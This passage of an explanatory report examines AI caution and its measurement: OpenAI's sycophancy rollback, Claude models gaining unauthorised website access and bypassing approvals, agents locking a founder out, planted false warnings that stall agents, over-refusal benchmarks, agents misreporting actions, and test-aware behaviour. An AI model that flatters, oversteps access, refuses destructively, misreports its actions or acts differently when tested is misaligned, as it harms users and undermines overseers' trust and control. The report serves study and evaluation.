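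In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, caused the model to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it traced the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but ordinary tests and user trials looked good, and OpenAI had not tested specifically for flattery before release. It promised to add such a test and to treat problems like this as reasons to block a launch.

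Restoring the old model dealt with the immediate failure with little effort, because the old version was ready and OpenAI knew how it behaved. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery, which was the wider lesson, because a company that only restored the old version could make the same mistake with the next update.

Later in 2025, after a family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, the company tightened how ChatGPT handled people in distress. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and said that new tools would allow OpenAI to relax them in most cases. That month OpenAI also reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Anthropic's later announcements included no such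 measure of dangerous responses. OpenAI's figure would have been more useful if the company had also reported how often ChatGPT was needlessly guarded in ordinary conversations.

All three companies reviewed their caution within months. They had commercial reasons to do so, because paying customers could see Google's pause, ChatGPT's restrictions and Fable's interruptions. Caution may last much longer when the people it affects can't complain or don't know what they are missing.

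### Unintended actions on real websites

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in its own tests. It later said it was planning an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. On October 9 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

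Anthropic described the impact as minimal. It nevertheless suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those that had caused no trouble.

That lesson is broad, but the cost-ratio rule supports it better than the word "all" might suggest. Anthropic loses fairly little by taking the precaution, because it can run many evaluations on copies of websites, and the people who run the real sites never agreed to take part. The two-month delay also suggests that Anthropic could not count on catching the next case quickly.

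However, the suspension does not address the tendency to work around restrictions, which remains wherever Claude has internet access. Some of the reported actions occurred during internal use, not evaluations. A run of evaluations without incidents would therefore be poor evidence that the model had improved, as with the protective button in the experiments on fear. To test for improvement, Anthropic would need to build restrictions into the copied websites and count how often the model tries to get around them.

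Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for similar behavior and found it significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to look for resources outside its test environment when given an impossible task. But the model could still sometimes bypass requests for approval, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had fewer tests with impossible tasks than it wanted. It also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic had made some progress on the cause, but not enough to show that restoring live internet access would be safe.

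### The agents that locked out a user

In November 2026, a group of AI agents locked one of a startup's founders out of the company's AI system. The lock-out lasted more than 24 hours, according to *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026). The incident set off a dispute over whether safety training can make an agent act against the person it works for.

The founder's business partner, Simeon Campos, thinks it can. In *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (2026), posted under the name simeon_c, Campos points out that attackers use persistent and sophisticated methods to get dangerous help from models, so developers train models to resist far more pressure than any person could. Campos argues that this training leaves "local traumas", which make a model suspicious and hostile towards anything that resembles a forbidden topic, and that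 the model may then act against an innocent user. This claim about behaviour can be tested without deciding whether a model can have anything like a trauma.

If Campos is right, this is an unusually harmful over-reaction, because an agent that seizes control of a system causes a new failure, while one that refuses a harmless request only wastes somebody's time. The over-refusal studies described earlier make part of the argument plausible, since they show that refusals spread to requests that resemble the training examples. They don't show that hostility spreads too, because they mostly measured whether a model answered a question, not what it might do with access to a company's accounts.

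Campos also observes that recent incidents have clustered around cybersecurity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents that work on security often have the access and tools to do damage. More of their mistakes would become incidents even if safety training had no effect on these agents.

Campos proposes three investigations:

- **A gradient of topics.** Researchers would give models a series of tasks ranging from nearly cybersecurity to plainly unrelated, and measure how often the models act against the user or take drastic steps. Campos predicts a steep rise near the forbidden topics.
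- **A review of real attacks.** OpenAI and Anthropic would each estimate what share of recent serious cyber incidents involved its models, and double the figure to allow for the other company. If the result is above 50%, Campos would remove the cyber safeguards trained into the models.
- **A comparison of safeguards.** Researchers would combine models that have more or less safety training with content filters of varying strictness, and see which combinations produce hostile behaviour.

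The first is the most informative, and in effect measures a generalization gradient for hostility instead of fear. But it has to control for access. An agent that can change passwords in one task should be able to change them in every task, whether the task concerns security or holiday bookings. Otherwise the gradient might only show where agents have the most opportunity to do harm.

The second figure includes the attacks that got through but not those that the safeguards prevented, so it would be weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. A value above 50% might mean that the safeguards are useless, as Campos suggests, or that attackers value these models so highly that weaker safeguards would lead to far more attacks.

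For the third, researchers would have to choose the models carefully. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ in the safeguards that Anthropic has lifted, so researchers could learn something about filters by comparing them, but little about refusals trained into the weights. Campos weakly suspects that filters alone might cause some hostility, since a filter can end an agent's run.

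Several other explanations fit the lock-out at least as well. The agents may have influenced each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written before the lock-out, warns that agents which are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and that many copies of a model may adopt the same bad idea at once. The agents may also have mistaken the founder for an intruder, in which case they needed a better way to check who was in charge. Or they may simply have been stubborn. As hadad notes, developers train models to hold firm against persuasive objections once they have refused, because attackers use such objections too. That could turn a brief misunderstanding into a day-long lock-out, even if the agents weren't hostile at first.

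Rerunning the same job with one agent, and again with proof of the founder's identity, would help separate these explanations, which one incident can't do. Campos's best guess is that most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters, should be removed, and that biology should keep its filters but not its trained-in refusals. One incident is weak evidence for these changes, and Campos says that such a consequential decision needs experimental evidence first.

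hadad leaves aside what models should refuse and asks how they should do it. On this view, an agent should stop, tell the user and do nothing else, except perhaps in very extreme cases. The company that provides the model may ban an account or call the police, but the agent should not make that decision itself.

This rule has a security reason as well as a moral one. If an agent locks out anyone who appears to be doing something terrible, an attacker can plant a file that makes an innocent user look guilty, and the agent will lock that user out. Serious criminals can run their agents in isolated environments where a lock-out achieves nothing, so lock-outs would mostly harm legitimate users. hadad imagines a false alarm during maintenance at a hospital that leaves doctors unable to open patients' records in the middle of a procedure.

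The same argument applies to passing blocked requests to a weaker model, which hadad counts as another destructive refusal. An attacker might hide text about hacking in a document the agent is reading, so that the safeguards pass the job to a model that is easier to manipulate. This is a drawback of the method that made Fable 5's large safety margin practical. For agents that handle untrusted documents, stopping may be safer, even though it disrupts the user's work more.

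Developers can adopt Hadad's rule without knowing whether Campos is right, because the rule limits the damage from a mistaken refusal, whatever the cause. If the maintenance agent suspects that a customer's request is fraudulent, it should leave the database and the customer's password alone and report why.

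## Testing for too little and too much caution

To catch both too little and too much caution, developers have to test dangerous and harmless cases together and report the two error rates separately. A maintenance agent that refuses every job would pass a test that only checks whether it deletes another live database, and one that never asks before acting would pass a test that only counts finished jobs.

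*AgentAbstain* tests for both too little and too much caution, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing date, that makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that ignores the detail and acts with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 practically tied with it, but Gemini mostly erred by acting when it shouldn't have, while Opus erred about equally in both directions. Like plain accuracy, the paired score doesn't show whether a model needs to be more or less cautious.

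### A test set for the database agent

The developers can build the disguised repeats from the one naming scheme and one type of storage they kept out of the training data. The numbers are again only a starting point.

| Kind of case | Example | Right response | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | The original job, rerun on a copy | Ask | 50 |
| Disguised repeats | An ambiguous name in the unseen naming scheme, or an ambiguous storage folder | Ask | 300 |
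| Contrast pairs | The same request twice, where the customer has confirmed the exact database in only one | Ask in one, delete in the other | 300 pairs |
| Growing distance | One request in five versions, each with a slightly clearer name | Ask at first, then delete | 100 sets |
| Unrelated work | Reports, backups and clean-ups with clear names | As before | 1,000 |

The developers should run all of these before and after the fix and plot how often the agent asks against how far each case is from the accident. The resulting curve is a generalization gradient for the fix. Here are invented results for three possible fixes.

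| Agent | Same job again | Disguised repeat | Slightly clearer name | Clear name, same customer | Clear name, other customer | Unrelated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 4% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Memorised fix | 100% | 7% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Blunt fix | 100% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 88% | 35% |
| Well-scoped fix | 98% | 95% | 60% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

The memorised fix looks perfect when tested only on exact repeats, and the blunt fix looks best when the test includes all the dangerous cases but no harmless ones. The "before" row is also needed because, if the agent already asked about a third of clear names, the fix would be wrongly blamed for that caution.

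The developers should check both what the agent wrote and what it did to the copied database. In 115 runs of *AgentAbstain*, or 2.6%, an agent took the action it should have withheld and then told the user it had held back. The developers should also run each case several times. When the researchers ran the whole test three times with GPT-5.5, the outcome varied on 16.2% of the tasks that called for restraint.

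### Calculating d′

Suppose a filter blocks 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. After an incident, its developers try two changes. With the first, the filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 28% of harmless ones. With the second, it blocks 95% and 2%. The developers can compare the changes by converting each rate to its position on the bell curve, using the spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV, and then subtracting the value for harmless requests from the value for harmful ones.

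| Version | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | z(harmful) | z(harmless) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 2% | 0.84 | −2.05 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| First change | 99% | 28% | 2.33 | −0.58 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| Second change | 95% | 2% | 1.64 | −2.05 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The first change only moved the threshold, which needs no retraining. The second improved discrimination.

A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z-value, so statisticians usually add half a case to the count and one to the total, which turns 100 out of 100 into 99.5%. Small samples also make rates hard to compare. With 20 harmful requests, chance could easily produce the difference between blocking 16 (80%) and blocking 19 (95%).

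*AgentAbstain* shows that the same instruction can help some models and harm another. The researchers told models, in strong terms, to check each request and hold back if anything was wrong. Opus 4.7 then held back on 40.7% of the tasks it should have done, up from 18.8%. Its ability to tell these tasks from those it should have held back on hardly changed (d′ went from 1.73 to 1.77), and its paired score fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. Gemini 3 Flash had been much too ready to act, and the instruction raised its paired score from 40.1% to 62.9% and its d′ from 1.49 to 1.90. The researchers knew which kinds of trap the test contained when they wrote the instruction, so the gain in discrimination may be smaller elsewhere.

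### Tests of over-refusal in chat

Most published tests of over-refusal consist of harmless requests that sound harmful. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues first released in 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Llama 2, with its standard system prompt, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. The researchers concluded that it was reacting too strongly to particular words. XSTest is small, with only 25 safe prompts of each type, and it has been public for so long that a model may score well partly because it saw the prompts in training.

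OR-Bench is much larger, covering 80,000 prompts and 32 models, according to *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026). Language models wrote and checked the prompts, so some of the "harmless" ones may not be harmless. Models that were safer on the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, as one would expect if the models differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing. A developer who reports only the results on the harmless prompts could therefore improve the score by making the model less safe.

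FalseReject (2025) has about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories and pairs each prompt with a response that reasons about how to interpret the request. Developers can use it for training as well as testing, and FalseReject reports that training on these responses reduces over-refusal without weakening safety. But a model trained on FalseReject should then be evaluated on a different test.

All three score what a model writes, which doesn't reliably predict what an agent does. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five models 2,304 prompts and compared their chat answers with their use of tools. Models would refuse unsafe requests in chat and then carry them out through a tool, in some cases for 66% of the requests they had refused.

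### Tests for agents that act

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varies how risky a task looks separately from whether the agent has permission to do it. It starts with a harmful task and derives three others that use the same tools and similar steps. One is plainly harmless, one looks risky but is authorised, and one looks routine but is forbidden. For the maintenance agent, the risky-looking task might be wiping a production database that the customer retired yesterday and has approved for deletion. The routine-looking one might be tidying a "staging" folder that turns out to hold live data.

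| Model | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

An agent can fail an authorised task because it is too cautious or because the task is too hard. The two Qwen rows suggest that caution was the main reason, since the uncensored version completed most of the tasks that the ordinary one did not. Kimi K3 completed twice as many of these tasks as GPT-5.5 and was just as safe, so GPT-5.5's caution did not make it any safer on this test.

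Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to rewrite an agent's reasoning just before its next action. With an untrained version of this model, GPT-5.5 completed 46.7% of the risky-looking tasks, but its safety on the forbidden ones fell to 87.6%. With the trained version, it completed 57.8% and its safety stayed at 99.5%. Training seems to have helped the agent tell the two kinds of task apart, although the training data followed the same design as the test. The scores also depend on the judgments of a language model. Human reviewers usually scored within one point of it on a four-point scale, but one point can separate a pass from a fail. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of longer tasks, the judge is asked to distinguish needless refusals from those justified by a policy or a missing approval.

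Something an agent reads can also make it needlessly cautious. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) took 51 harmless tasks from *AgentAbstain* and planted a false warning, labelled as unverified, in material the agent would see. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent completed without the warning but not with it.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to put caution first |
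|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

The agents were in a sense following the cautious instructions, which were to stop at any sign of a hold or restriction. But a company might well write such instructions after losing a database, and an old comment saying "do not touch" could then block a clean-up indefinitely. An ordinary test would not reveal this problem, since Gemini still completed 96% of the tasks when there was no false warning.

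The wording of a warning may matter as much as its content. Xiao described the same legal hold on a document either in emphatic warning language or as plain facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven tasks with the emphatic wording and in none with the plain wording. Seven tasks are very few, and the effect did not appear for this model in a second set of tasks about publishing, so it is too early to conclude that agents react only to alarming words. The test set for the maintenance agent should still include both false alarms and dry descriptions of real danger.

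Telling agents to check a warning against official records before obeying it helped them complete far more tasks that contained false warnings. Gemini completed all 15, up from 13% under the cautious instructions, and GPT-5.4 completed 73%, up from 33%. Xiao had labelled in advance how trustworthy each source was, which a real company would have to do itself.

### Counting rare failures

If a fixed agent completes n test jobs without a failure, its failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is p and the jobs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

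p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If 2,000 jobs run without a failure, the developers can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.15%. To show that it is below 0.033%, or one in 3,000, they need about 9,000 such jobs. If one job fails, they need about 14,200 in total.

Even a good agent may fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 59% chance of failing at least once in 9,000 jobs. Its developers may then be tempted to make small changes and repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly one in 3,000 passes 5% of the time, but if the changes don't improve it, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

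The test jobs also have to resemble those the agent will meet. Nine thousand reruns of 20 old jobs would reveal little about how the agent would handle the next customer's job.

Repeating each job is still worthwhile, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and if it had wrongly flagged one in 10,000, those errors alone would have marked 63% of the requests. But Olmo 3 reached only 17.9%, so the judge's error rate on that model's answers must have been much lower. Most of the Llama answers it flagged were therefore probably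 harmful.

### Making failures common enough to count

Importance sampling is a cheaper way to measure a rare failure. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it fails often, count its failures, and give each one a weight:

weight = probability under the real model / probability under the altered copy

If the altered copy fails 10% of the time, and the real model is a thousand times less likely to produce each of those failures, then the real model fails about 0.01% of the time. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this method than with direct counting. The method works well only if the altered copy fails in the same ways as the real model.

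*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the fix itself, in this case fine-tuning, to make failures common. In their example, they fine-tuned a small model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Both the original and the fine-tuned model typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, so counting mistakes directly could not show that the fix had helped. Telling the two models apart took a few hundred thousand attempts.

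ALE compares the probabilities that the two models give to each next word. It then pushes the original model in the opposite direction to the fix, by one or more steps of the same size, until failures are frequent. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly a straight line, which the method extends back to the fixed model. At 4.5 steps beyond the original, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12%. If the rate fell fourfold with each step, the fixed model, another 5.5 steps back, would fail 12% / 4^5.5, or about 0.006% of the time. (The fourfold figure is invented. The researchers estimate the slope from the probabilities of the failures themselves.)

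Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. That is accurate enough for the maintenance agent's developers to learn whether they have a problem. But ALE needs the full word probabilities of both models, which outside customers of a commercial model often can't get, and the estimate will be wrong if the line bends.

### Searching for failures and forecasting them

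Another approach is to have people or programs keep adjusting a request until the agent makes a mistake. This proves that the failure is possible and provides a new test case, but it does not show how often the failure will happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can also miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

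Jones and colleagues instead forecast the worst cases from a small test set. For each request, they measure the probability p that the model misbehaves, which can be informative even when no misbehaviour occurs. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. If the points form a straight line, they extend it. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Each tenfold step in rarity then multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The forecast is that one request in 10,000 has at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 13% chance.

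Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that the line stays straight and that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. An attacker who adapts to the model would break the second assumption.

The forecast can also fail on ordinary data. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word when given real prompts marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This can happen when the large set contains a rare kind of request that the small one lacks. If every test job comes from customers with tidy naming schemes, we can't extrapolate from those jobs to what happens with an untidy one.

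### Predicting side effects from the training data

Developers would prefer to know before training whether a fix will make the agent too cautious. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) test whether this is possible. They fine-tuned 17 models on various selections from 32 datasets, including one in which the assistant refuses ordinary history questions, and measured 16 kinds of side effect, including excessive refusal. They counted a side effect only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training caused in the same model.

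Leading models predicted these side effects poorly when simply asked, and some did no better than chance. The researchers' own system did better, using a language model to read the training data and rate how strongly the data pushes towards the side effect and towards bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common the side effect is and how prone the model was to it before training. Given one case where a side effect appeared and one where it did not, the system gives the first a higher probability about 80% of the time.

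These predictions are useful but far from reliable. They were about 70% accurate on a test with equal numbers of cases with and without side effects, but side effects appeared in only 22% of the original test cases. If the method catches 70% of side effects and raises a false alarm in 30% of the other cases, only about 40% of its warnings will be right. The 80% figure also covers all 16 side effects together, so excessive refusal alone may be easier or harder to predict. The researchers measured side effects with multiple-choice questions after training on 1,000 examples, which is quite different from observing an agent at work. For now, a warning is a good reason to add harmless cases to the test set, but the absence of a warning doesn't justify leaving them out.

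### When the model recognises the test

A test is less informative if the model can detect that it is one. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of safety training can fit a model to the tests that exposed its failures, and may even teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Suppose the old maintenance agent deleted live data in 10% of the dangerous test cases and the new one does so in 1%, but also writes more often that a job looks like a test. Some of the improvement could come from the new agent behaving well only when a job looks like a test, and the test results alone can't show how much.

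An agent's recognition that it is being tested can distort either error rate. The agent may ask before acting more often in a test than at work, which would hide under-reaction and exaggerate over-caution. It might also reasonably delete a database because it recognises it as a copy.

One remedy is to build the tests from real job records, keeping the original names, dates and clutter. Another is a shadow run, in which the new version receives real jobs and the software records its commands without carrying them out. If the agent asks about 1% of clear names in shadow runs and 10% in tests, the tests are poor predictors of how it behaves on real jobs. Shadow runs suit single decisions better than long jobs, because later steps depend on the results of earlier commands, which were not carried out.

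### Why field data is needed

Test makers choose harmless cases that are hard, so the error rate on a test overstates the rate in ordinary use. An agent might ask needlessly in 30% of contrast pairs but in under 1% of everyday jobs. Measuring how much time the fix adds in practice therefore requires testing on everyday jobs.

Suppose the agent stops 150 times in 10,000 jobs, and reviewers find that 60 of those stops were needless. The false-positive rate is then about 0.6%. The reviewers should look at all the stops or a random sample of them, not just those that customers complain about. They should also check a sample of jobs where the agent went ahead, because a careless deletion may cause no visible trouble for months.

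### A release rule

The developers now have two error rates and have to decide whether to release the fix. Let r be the share of jobs that are dangerous, H the share of those that the agent stops, and FA the share of harmless jobs that it stops. If L is the loss from an accident and q the cost of a needless question, then

average cost per job = r × (1 − H) × L + (1 − r) × FA × q

This applies the cost-ratio rule to a whole version of the agent instead of a single decision. The table uses the rates from the d′ example and assumes that a question takes five minutes and that one job in 2,000 is dangerous.

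| Version | Cost per 2,000 jobs if an accident loses 5,000 minutes | If it loses 50,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original (80% and 2%) | 1,200 | 10,200 |
| Lower threshold (99% and 28%) | 2,850 | 3,300 |
| Better discrimination (95% and 2%) | 450 | 2,700 |

Lowering the threshold more than doubles the overall time lost with the smaller accident loss, but cuts it by two thirds with the larger one. The agent that better distinguishes dangerous jobs from harmless ones loses the least time in both columns. If an accident lost 200,000 minutes, the agent with the lowered threshold would lose less time than the better agent (4,800 minutes against 10,200), but the developers could then lower the better agent's threshold too. It would stop 99% of dangerous jobs and only 8.5% of harmless ones, and lose about 2,850 minutes.

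The developers should release a version only if its total loss is lower than the present version's under a pessimistic estimate of its misses. If it missed five dangerous cases in a test of 100, its true miss rate could plausibly be 10%. With the smaller loss per miss, the total would be 700 minutes instead of 450, still well below the present version's 1,200, so the fix passes. For a loss that nobody will quantify, they also need a fixed limit on the failure rate and enough trials without a failure to show that the agent meets it. If a version fails either condition, they can keep the present one and have it ask about every ambiguous name in the meantime.

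The least certain number in the formula is r, which is based on one accident in 2,000 jobs. If field data showed that only one job in 20,000 was dangerous, lowering the threshold would no longer be worthwhile, even with the larger loss. The total loss over 20,000 jobs would be about 28,500 minutes, compared with 12,000 if the agent were left unchanged.
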